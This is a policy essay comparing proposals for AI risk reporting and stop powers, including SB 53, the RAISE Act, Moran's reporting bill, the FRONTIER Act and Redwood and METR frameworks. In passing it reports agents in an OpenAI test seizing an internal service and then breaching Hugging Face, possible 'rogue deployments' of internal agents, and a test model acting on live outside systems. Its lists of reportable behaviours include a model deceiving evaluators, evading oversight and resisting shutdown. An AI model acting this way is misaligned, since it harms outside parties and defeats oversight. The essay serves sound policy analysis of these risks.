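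Their objection to the 15-day deadline is harder to answer. They had incidents in mind, but the deadline could be a bigger problem for dangers found in testing. When someone has been hurt, the company at least knows something happened, whereas a surprising test result may come from a faulty grader or a lucky run. Outside biologists may also need weeks to determine whether an amateur could use the model's answer, so a company that files within three days might have to withdraw its report in the fourth week.

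A general assessment avoids this by letting the company finish its work first. But the law could accept a short first notice, marked as uncertain, and a fuller one later, much as SB 53 does for incidents. Legislators could also follow New York and start the reporting period only when the developer reasonably believes the danger is real. Officials would still receive some false alarms, which is a real drawback of early reporting.

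Compelled disclosure also raises a constitutional question. Bommasani and colleagues explain that US courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than when it is highly subjective. How often a model completed a dangerous task seems closer to plain fact than a company's opinion that its overall risk is low. A requirement to publish general assessments may therefore be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than a requirement to report specific risks, although deciding whether a result amounts to a catastrophic risk also takes judgment.

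### Redwood's fuller report

Redwood Research shares the preference for a general report but would give the company far less freedom over its content. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* sets a demanding standard: the report should contain all significant non-public information that would help a reader estimate catastrophic risk at the company, now and in the near future. It would cover:

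- whether the company followed its safety commitments, and how effective they were;
- incidents, including misaligned behaviour by models, security failures and mistakes that could raise future risk if nobody corrected them;
- interviews with employees about present risks and what they expect next;
- risks that the company lacks the evidence to rule out.

The company would not have to state how high the risk is. Readers who disagree about AI could draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and the author thinks they disagree so widely that collecting that evidence should be the priority.

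The author contrasts this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to develop or use. Asking researchers for a safety case makes them advocates who look for reasons the model is safe. The author also expects that a company unable to make a good case would very likely carry on anyway, so its staff would feel pressure to produce a bad one. Companies could play down problems in a risk report too, but the writers' job would at least be to present the best evidence on both sides.

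A compliance review checks only whether a company obeyed its own safety policy. Redwood Research considers current policies extremely weak and vague, so a company could follow its policy faithfully and still be dangerous. This is a problem for those who favor light duties, because under SB 53 companies write the frameworks they must then obey.

The author also considers a serious argument for safety cases, which is that companies control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for bad news. People may take a lack of evidence of danger as a reason to go ahead with development, but they may conclude that it should stop if a company is asked to prove safety and can't. The author agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but doubts that a poor safety case would lead to strong action, and fears that preparing one would make employees less likely to look for risks. A company could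 still include a safety case in its risk report, where others could criticize it.

That answer depends on a guess about politics. A regulator with the power to refuse permission might treat a poor safety case very differently than a newspaper reader would. Where no such regulator exists, as in California, a report full of evidence does seem more useful than an argument for safety that nobody has the power to reject.

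Companies would redact the report under a published policy, mainly to protect intellectual property and withhold dangerous information. Outside experts with no financial conflict would review the report and the redactions, and say publicly whether the redactions hid important evidence. They could also ask the company for more information. Redwood Research would ideally like outsiders to write the report, with the same access as full employees but outside the company's management structure.

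The author expects all this to be "somewhat expensive and complex", and is therefore open to delaying the full requirement until AI can make algorithmic progress about 1.5 times faster, or can do the work of some entry-level technical employees of 2024. The author also sees merit in starting once companies can no longer clearly rule out catastrophic risk, which all frontier companies already seemed unable to do. Either way, companies should begin with trial reports at once.

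### METR's case for reporting by the calendar

METR's main objection to current practice is that it treats models as harmless until release, which is when developers usually assess them. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that a company's own use of a model can create unacceptable risks, and that even storing a powerful model's weights is dangerous because someone might steal them. METR still considered testing before release probably necessary.

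The breach supports that objection. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a report tied to release might not have covered it.

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) instead describes a plan to assess each company as a whole at regular intervals and combine the results into a picture of the industry. METR tried this in early 2026 at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to their most capable internal models. Its *Progress Report* (2026) calls the periodic approach "much more promising" for misalignment risk than assessing single models at public release. METR also found that agents completed some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, so Redwood's condition about entry-level employees may already have been met.

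METR does not want to leave the contents to the company either. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining a developer's internal incidents, whether training may have hidden evidence of worse behaviour, whether agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

Cotra would publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Competitors could then try one another's safety methods, and outside scientists could judge both the companies and the evaluators. She compares the work to science and says investigators should form hypotheses about risk and look for ways to test them, including hypotheses that no company has made a claim about.

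### Whether risk has to be judged as a whole

METR's first exercise illustrates how dangers interact. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. A reader told only about the agents' ability would overestimate the danger, or underestimate it if told only about the investigators. METR therefore had to study capabilities, behaviour and monitoring together to judge the risk.

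OpenAI's early warnings, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, are also easier to understand together. An employee who had to compile all three for a risk report would have had good reason to ask whether they were connected.

It is also true that a list of known dangers hides unknown ones. A company that has reported no specific dangers may have a safe model, or it may have tested badly. Redwood's report would distinguish these cases by naming the risks that the company could not rule out. A duty to report only when a danger is found would not reveal that a company had never run the relevant test. But this helps the light-duty camp very little, because a vague summary under SB 53 can also omit that the test was never run.

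Some dangers, however, are clear enough to report on their own. If a company discovers that its model can help amateurs make a virus, it doesn't need to finish assessing its cybersecurity or its internal agents before it warns anyone. The wider assessment might show that the company's filters block nearly all such requests, which officials would want to know, but the company could tell them later.

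The next general report can be a long way off. If discoveries are equally likely on any day, the average wait is half the reporting interval, or about six and a half weeks for quarterly reports and six months for yearly ones. Writing and review add to the wait. METR published its first industry assessment in May 2026, using evidence from February and March, and its next assessment period began in August. The early signs at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face both fell between the two periods.

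METR warned in May, before the breach, that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. This general warning was useful, but nobody could have learned from it in July that agents had just taken over a service inside OpenAI. Hugging Face was compromised six days after the takeover was discovered, and general reports could not practically be published often enough to give warning in that time.

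Careful outside review lengthens the delay. METR's *Updates* page dates its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report to October 20 and November 5. The extra time can be worthwhile. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it that the risk from automated research was very low. A system that relies only on reviewed general reports therefore has to trade speed against reliability.

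Redwood and METR do not object to including specific findings in reports. Redwood's standard would require the next report to include the virus finding and the evidence for it, because the finding is significant and not public. The two organizations' reasoning counts against a duty to report only separate findings, since nobody would then be responsible for assessing the overall risk, but not against requiring early notice as well. The company could tell the state about the virus in May, then use its next general report to explain how far the finding, and any response to it, had changed the risk.

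## The case for a duty to report specific risks

A general report can show how dangerous a company's work is as a whole, but it usually comes too late to warn anyone about last week's discovery. People who want a duty to report specific risks start from that delay. Their argument has four steps:

- Developers learn of dangers in their models before anyone else does.
- Governments, other companies and possible victims could protect people if they knew.
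- A developer bears most of the cost of telling them, but only part of the cost of keeping quiet.
- Developers will therefore tell others less than the public needs unless the law requires it.

### Who finds out first

The claim that labs learn about risks first is mostly right. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that companies use their newest models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it.

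Outsiders sometimes notice an event first, as Hugging Face did, and developers can be slow to notice what their models have done. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model under test sent to the Philadelphia police in July, which Anthropic did not detect until late September. Outsiders could notice these events because they happened outside the company, but when a tester discovers that a model can do something dangerous, usually only the company knows.

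### What it costs to tell, and to keep quiet

A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor could find this information as valuable as someone trying to prevent the next failure would. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. Customers may also leave, perhaps for a competitor that found the same danger and didn't report it.

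A company that keeps quiet about a danger also bears some of the resulting cost, but other people bear most of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a newly found danger has an expected cost of $200 million and a warning would cut that by a quarter, or $50 million. If the company would pay only a tenth of the damage itself, through lawsuits and lost business, the warning saves it $5 million. If giving the warning costs the company $10 million, it does better by keeping quiet, even though the warning would prevent five times that much in expected damage. A company has the same incentive whenever its own share of the savings is smaller than its cost of giving the warning.

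Companies do have some reasons to disclose risks. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosure earns the trust of governments and the public. News that a model is very good at hacking can even serve as advertising. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites Business Insider journalist Pranav Dixit, who made roughly that complaint about OpenAI. But companies don't advertise failures in their safeguards, such as a safety filter that fails half the time.

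Under a voluntary system, each company decides which findings to share, when and with whom. Labs do disclose some dangers. In October, Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to warn one another about certain threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities, though according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), it is unclear how they do this. But California alleges that OpenAI had made public only about a third of the loss-of-control incidents it had counted.

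### Whether anyone would act

The weakest step is the claim that somebody would act on the warning. In the example above, the warning was worth $50 million only because it cut the danger by a quarter. If an office files the report and tells nobody, the danger might fall by 2%, and the warning would then be worth $4 million but still cost $10 million. Arnold and Llerena likewise argue that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society pays for the reporting and gets little of the benefit.

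Cal OES has some of these limits. It cannot halt a test, and it mostly handles emergencies such as fires and earthquakes. It has some AI expertise, since Michael Chen, who worked with Ziosi on the Carnegie Endowment's report, now works there. Arnold and Llerena think states will often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security risks, so the federal government will usually have to lead. They also criticize state laws that restrict what officials can share about companies' internal use of AI.

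Still, a warning can be useful even if the person who receives it has no power over the developer. An official who heard about the virus finding could ask other labs to try the same prompts on their own models, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could watch for suspicious orders. Helping Hugging Face would have been harder. Officials could have learned from a report on July 8 that agents in a hacking test had taken over a service inside OpenAI, but nobody yet knew which outside company the agents would attack. The argument therefore depends on sending reports to people who understand them and are allowed to warn others.

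### Earlier proposals

The idea is older than SB 53. President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to give the federal government information about them, including safety test results. Georgetown University's research center CSET (2024) urged Congress to write that requirement into law as a first step towards an early warning system. Congress did not, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, wanted developers to report safety-critical information to industry and civil society as well as to government. They thought this would help other developers manage risks and help policymakers write better-targeted rules.

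In the opening findings of SB 53, the California Legislature wrote that timely reporting lets the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. This is the argument for a duty to report specific risks, though the act does not impose one.

Several bills in Congress take other approaches. The AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit information to the Department of Energy and bar them from deploying new models until they did, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require developers to report potential hazards that a licensed outside auditor discovered, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing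 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That requirement covers only what auditors find, although a company's own testers will often find a danger sooner.

The FRONTIER Act, which followed that draft, shortened the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In September, two Democratic and two Republican senators proposed a transparency bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*).

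### The "sound-the-alarm" bill

Another federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes much closer to a duty to report specific risks. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on June 25, 2026. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* almost certainly refers to this bill when it quotes an unnamed sponsor calling an unnamed bill a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". CNA mentioned a duty to report attempts to evade human oversight, which is the first item on Moran's list, and Moran described his bill as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

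The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models and developers it covers. The Secretary could set thresholds based on capability, so a dangerous model would not escape merely because its developer used less computing power. Developers of covered models would have to report:

- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators or evaluators, get around safeguards or resist shutdown;
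- theft of model weights, or an attempt with a credible chance of success;
- capabilities that could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure;
- evidence that a model, unprompted, can greatly speed up AI research in ways that could seriously affect security or public safety;
- capabilities that could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons when they otherwise could not;
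- near misses in which serious harm of one of these kinds was likely and only luck, or someone else's conduct, prevented it.

The Secretary could add to the list by making rules. The virus finding would be reportable under this bill.

A developer must report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that reportable activity "has occurred". This wording still needs work because a capability, unlike a theft, doesn't occur on a particular day. Commerce would have to decide whether the seven days start with the first surprising test result or only after experts confirm it.

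Moran told Reuters that his bill might become law and win bipartisan support faster than the Great American AI Act because it is more targeted, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, also supports the bill. He says in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* that government needs "a reliable window" into dangerous capabilities and that the bill would provide one without dictating how companies innovate.

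### What should start the duty

Arnold and Llerena propose a broader test than Moran's list, under which companies would report the information most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. A company would have to report deception or loss of control, but the absence of both would not by itself excuse it from reporting. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to have the power to revise the rules so that officials can stop asking for reports of a kind of event once everyone understands it.

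This test targets the right information but is hard to follow. A company would have to guess what officials already understand, and two companies with the same finding might reasonably guess differently. Moran's list is easier to follow and enforce. Legislators could combine the two by writing a list into the law and letting an agency use Arnold and Llerena's test to update it.

OpenAI's request to California, published on August 21, is much narrower. The company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defines these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition fits the Hugging Face breach well. It probably excludes the July 5 takeover, because that service belonged to OpenAI, and it clearly excludes the virus finding. But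 monitoring would help companies notice incidents, which they must do before they can report them. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would not have sped up Anthropic's warning to the Philadelphia police.

In November, California's Government Operations Agency produced the report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from the state's Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson. In its summary of the report, the governor's office recommends expanded incident reporting but does not define the new incidents to be reported.

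Federal agencies have gone further in defining these incidents, though only in voluntary guidance. Hoefer explains that in October the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies defined a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The definition doesn't require harm to anyone outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses, and GovAI, an AI governance think tank, wants reporting systems to include them too. The White House's AI task force has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it has put a defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process.

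Widening the definition of an incident would still miss many dangerous capabilities. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broad definition that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. In the virus case, the model took no uninstructed action when it answered the testers' questions, and nobody came close to being hurt. A law meant to cover such findings has to name capabilities separately, as Moran's bill does.

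| | Trigger | Contents | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | Critical safety incident, usually after injury | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Cal OES; for urgent cases, an appropriate authority |
| Arnold and Llerena | Information most likely to change understanding of risk | Detailed answers about the event, the company's response and what remains dangerous | Short notice first where needed, fuller report later | Officials able to assess and act; others where appropriate |
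| OpenAI's request | Possible breach of a third party's security by a model in training or evaluation | No new requirements | No new deadline | No new recipient |
| California's November report | A wider range of incidents | Not set out in the Governor's summary | 48 hours, according to CalMatters | Not set out in the Governor's summary |
| Moran's bill | Listed behaviours, capabilities, thefts and near misses | Description, date found, causes, failed safeguards, implications | 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Secretary of Commerce; congressional leaders in urgent cases |

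### Contents, deadlines and use of the reports

A short incident report like those SB 53 requires would leave officials with many questions. Arnold and Llerena would want to know how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, which safeguards the company had removed and how much effort it took to regain control. They would also ask how the company found the problem, when it told the people affected and what it would change before it resumed testing. With these details, officials could tell whether the model had escaped from a strong system or a weak one.

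Moran's bill requires less in the first report, but it requires further reports as the company learns more and takes steps to reduce the risk. Its seven-day deadline would have been too long for Hugging Face, because a company that found the internal takeover on July 5 could have waited until July 12, the second day of the attack, to report it. The bill requires faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but OpenAI might not have thought on July 5 that there was one. Arnold and Llerena accept slower reports for many events, including ones like this breach, so that staff can fix the problem first, but slower reports are more useful for investigating an incident than for warning others.

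The bill would limit the legal risk a company takes on by reporting. Nobody could use a company's report as evidence against it in court, and no government could use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action. A plaintiff could still sue using evidence obtained independently. Agencies could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, and the Secretary could use it to enforce the reporting duty, with penalties of up to $2 million a day.

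These protections would make candid reports more likely, but they may restrict officials too much. Suppose a report shows that a model is too dangerous to leave on sale. Officials would be allowed to use the report to prevent the danger but not to regulate the developer, and restricting the model seems to do both. Congress should resolve that conflict before a court has to do it in an emergency.

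The Secretary of Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders and relevant committee chairs about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The department could also share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. The bill barely addresses warning other labs or possible victims, although the power to use the information to prevent harm would probably allow such warnings.

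### Whether OpenAI wants to burden its rivals

OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Governor Newsom had signed it, so its request for a stronger law has attracted suspicion. Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, argues that the proposed rules could create a "moat" around established labs because new companies would have to pay for monitoring technology, safety staff and review committees. He also says that such protections may be necessary even if they create a moat (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

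OpenAI's own statements support the objection. In 2025 it warned Newsom that large firms can absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". It now reports that its new safeguards have caused great cost and delay to its research. A smaller lab might not be able to afford similar safeguards.

But those costs come from monitoring and security, and requiring a company to report what it already knows is far cheaper. California could also apply the costly requirements only to the developers that SB 53 already counts as large. The drawback is that a small company's model can be dangerous too, and the California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that it may later need further legislation for such companies. A sensible compromise would require every frontier developer to report serious dangers and only the large ones to run expensive monitoring.

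On August 3, eighteen days before OpenAI made its request, Hugging Face's chief executive called for compulsory disclosure of hacks by AI agents. According to The Next Web, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI mocked OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 but still welcomed its specific request. OpenAI's motives matter less than the narrowness of its proposal, which covers the kind of incident it has already had to disclose and leaves out most other dangers.

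### Templates for internal use

The IAPS guide by Delaney and colleagues is the most developed template for reporting on models that companies use themselves. It separates the danger of a model misbehaving on its own from the danger of an employee or contractor misusing or stealing one. For each, the company examines means (the abilities needed to do harm, including the ability to hide it), motive (the inclination to do harm), and opportunity (the chance to do it undetected, given the company's access controls and monitoring).

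The company then decides when to report by asking three questions:

- Is the system riskier than any the company has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards or has had training that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out?
- If so, has something undermined the previous safety case, such as a rise in means, motive or opportunity, or a serious unforeseen incident?
- If the safety case still holds, have three months passed since the last report?

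If the safety case has failed, the company must send the regulator an updated one within 14 days. If only part of it has failed, a shorter update on that part is enough. Otherwise the company reports every three months, which catches small changes that add up.

This duty would serve mainly to update existing risk assessments, and less to raise an alarm. A safety case that relied on OpenAI's sandbox would have stopped being valid on July 5, but the new version would not have been due until July 19, after the attack. The template would also not have covered the virus finding, because it applies only to systems riskier than any the developer has released, and customers were already using the model involved.

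Even so, Delaney and colleagues' standards would improve any report. A company should give the strongest arguments against its own conclusions, which partly addresses Redwood Research's worry that safety cases turn researchers into advocates. It should also explain why it left out any expected evidence, since readers otherwise can't tell a deliberate omission from a test nobody ran. It should put details of how it guards against its own staff in a confidential annex.

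Charnock and colleagues list questions about a model's capabilities, its uses, its safeguards and the company's rules for it. They ask, for example, how long agents usually run without human guidance, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and what the company will do if it sees worrying behaviour. An official would need the answers to interpret a specific finding. An agent that alters its records, for instance, is more alarming in a company where few people check its work.

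A reporting duty could also require a company to describe how it has tried to defeat its own safeguards. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. A list of safeguards would not reveal such weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders.

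### A model report

In the hypothetical virus case, the company could cover its May finding in its next transparency report, in September, with one general sentence:

*We continue to test our models for biological risk and have strengthened our safeguards where testing showed a need.*

The sentence is true, and the company could probably publish it under SB 53 unless a court found it misleading. A specific-risk report on the same finding, filed under a seven-day deadline, might look like this. All the details are invented.

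| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The model released on March 2, now in use by customers |
| Dates | Found May 4; first report May 11 |
| Finding | With a new style of prompt, the model solves a laboratory problem that had stopped amateurs from producing a dangerous virus |
| Evidence | With filters off, 34 of 40 attempts gave a usable answer, against 2 of 40 with the prompts used before release. Two staff virologists graded the answers. Nobody tried them in a laboratory. |
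| Path to harm | A customer with basic training could get past one of the hardest steps, but would still need materials, equipment and other skills |
| Safeguards | With the normal filters on, 23 of 40 attempts still gave a usable answer |
| Signs of misuse | None in the last 30 days of customer records; the company keeps no older ones |
| Strongest reason for doubt | The graders knew the purpose of the test and may have been generous; outside experts will finish their review on May 29 |
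| Earlier assessment | The March conclusion that the model gives no significant help with biological weapons no longer holds |
| Others at risk | The prompts may work on other companies' models; the company has not tried |
| Steps taken | On May 5 the company blocked the style of prompt it had found; customers otherwise have the same access as before |
| Left out | The prompts and answers, which authorized officials may inspect |
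| Next update | June 1 |

Moran's bill would require the description, the date, the failed safeguard and the possible consequences. The reason for doubt and the explained omission are based on the work of Delaney and colleagues. Two entries are additions: the one on the March assessment would let officials correct a published claim, and the one on other companies' models would let them warn other labs.

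The company would already have nearly all of this information, and the report would fit on two pages. An official would learn from the report, but not from the general sentence, that someone had found a problem, that the filters fail more than half the time, and that the company has blocked only the prompts it knows about. Under Moran's bill, the Secretary of Commerce could then demand more records, but the bill gives the Secretary no express power to make the company restrict the model.

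## The case for a duty to act before harm occurs

The company with the virus finding could file that report under Moran's bill and lawfully keep selling the model the next day. Supporters of a duty to act think the law should at some point require a developer to reduce the danger, delay the model or stop.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations, from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, presented this view to Senate leaders in a September 16 letter. They welcomed the companies' voluntary steps toward openness but argued that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want the government to set mandatory safety standards, independent auditors to check every advanced model, and states to remain free to go further than Congress. They did not specify how much risk should require a company to stop.

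Lawmakers have tried two ways of writing a duty to act before harm occurs. Under the first, a developer must hold back any model above a stated level of risk without waiting for an order. Under the second, the developer may carry on until an official or a judge orders it to stop.

### Bars on release in California and New York

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, took the first approach. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer would have made that judgment first, and the Attorney General could have challenged it in court. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely, according to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation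 for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Newsom agreed that the state needed safety protocols and could not wait for a major catastrophe. But he wrote that the bill might restrict development at large companies at the expense of "the very innovation that fuels advancement", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. SB 53 was the compromise. An early draft still mentioned shutting models down, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that this was "a disclosure requirement only", so developers would not have needed the technical ability to shut a model down.

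New York came closer to barring release. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul first signed, in December 2025, required developers to test a model before deployment for an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and barred them from deploying it if they found one. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Mondaq notes that the act did not quantify "unreasonable". Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

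Hochul and the legislature had already agreed to amend the RAISE Act, and the final text of March 2026 dropped the ban. The Institute for Law & AI now groups the act with SB 53 as a law on transparency and incident reporting. None of the three state laws prohibits developers from releasing a model because it is too dangerous, but European rules at least require them to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable before they go ahead.

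### Powers to order a stop

Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have discussed a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove it was taking such steps and send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators were also debating a role for federal courts when the government wants to block a model it considers unsafe. They had not decided how much power the government would have.

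Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September. In November, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Cruz had since said he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, sets out a stopping power in far more detail. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process has two stages:

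- A provisional order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close for that. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide.
- A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

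Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years. The company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but could challenge a provisional one there only on constitutional grounds.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. A verifier who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The bill has been with House committees since July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead with a revised version without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to her changes.

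Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill, under which outside evaluators would review each developer periodically and report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The department, but no other federal agency, could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the state laws' threshold of harm, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

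Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft was still private in early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive has since gone further than his company's draft. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for a law, though he still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes them:

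- Companies would assess risk whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block the release, training or internal use of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work.
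- Regulators could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei left it to a qualified agency to set the thresholds rather than proposing any himself. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing development is not enough and wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

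California's November report revives part of the legislation that Governor Newsom vetoed. It recommends that the state have the power to shut down models in an emergency and that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their own. In his summary, Newsom does not define an emergency or name the office that would declare one. In September he raised the possibility of a special legislative session, but he leaves office in January, so his successor may have to decide what to do with the recommendations.

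| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Remedy | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues | No release | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then a court if the Attorney General sues | No deployment | Final text dropped the bar |
| Senate duty of care | Failure to take "reasonable" steps; a model the government considers unsafe | Secretary of Commerce, with a role for federal courts | Proof of care, government tests, perhaps a blocked release | Talks stalled |
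| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, with later court review | Suspension or restriction | In committee; Trahan is revising it |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed kind | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspension | Private draft |
| Amodei's outline | Unacceptable risk, or capability ahead of safety | Regulators | Block on release, training or internal use | Outline |
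| California's report | An emergency | The state | Immediate shutdown | Recommendation |

The federal proposals also have to get past President Trump. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he said in September that existing powers were adequate, and that he prefers "self-policing" and the voluntary White House Accord. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats by Lau and colleagues' count. To override a veto, they would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

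### A one-in-fifty chance

The differences between these proposals matter most when a danger is serious but not obviously close. Suppose a large developer finishes testing a new model, and the tests suggest a one-in-fifty chance that, while on sale, the model will enable an attack that kills more than 50 people. Nobody knows of a plot or has any reason to think an attack is near.

Under SB 53 as it stands, the developer would summarize its assessment in a transparency report and could release the model the same day, unless its own framework forbade that.

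SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would probably have required more, because their test was unreasonable risk and did not depend on timing. US courts often judge whether someone took reasonable care with a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is due if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

If an attack would do $1 billion in damage and has a one-in-fifty chance of happening, the expected damage is $20 million, so the developer should pay for any safeguard that would prevent the attack for less than that. If the attack started an epidemic that did $100 billion in damage, the expected damage would be $2 billion, which might justify a long delay in releasing the model. A developer could still have released the model after adding safeguards, if the remaining risk was reasonable.

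The Senate's duty of care would lead to a similar calculation. The developer would have to take reasonable precautions, but it might not have to hold the model back. It would have to prove it had taken those precautions only if the Secretary asked, which might never happen.

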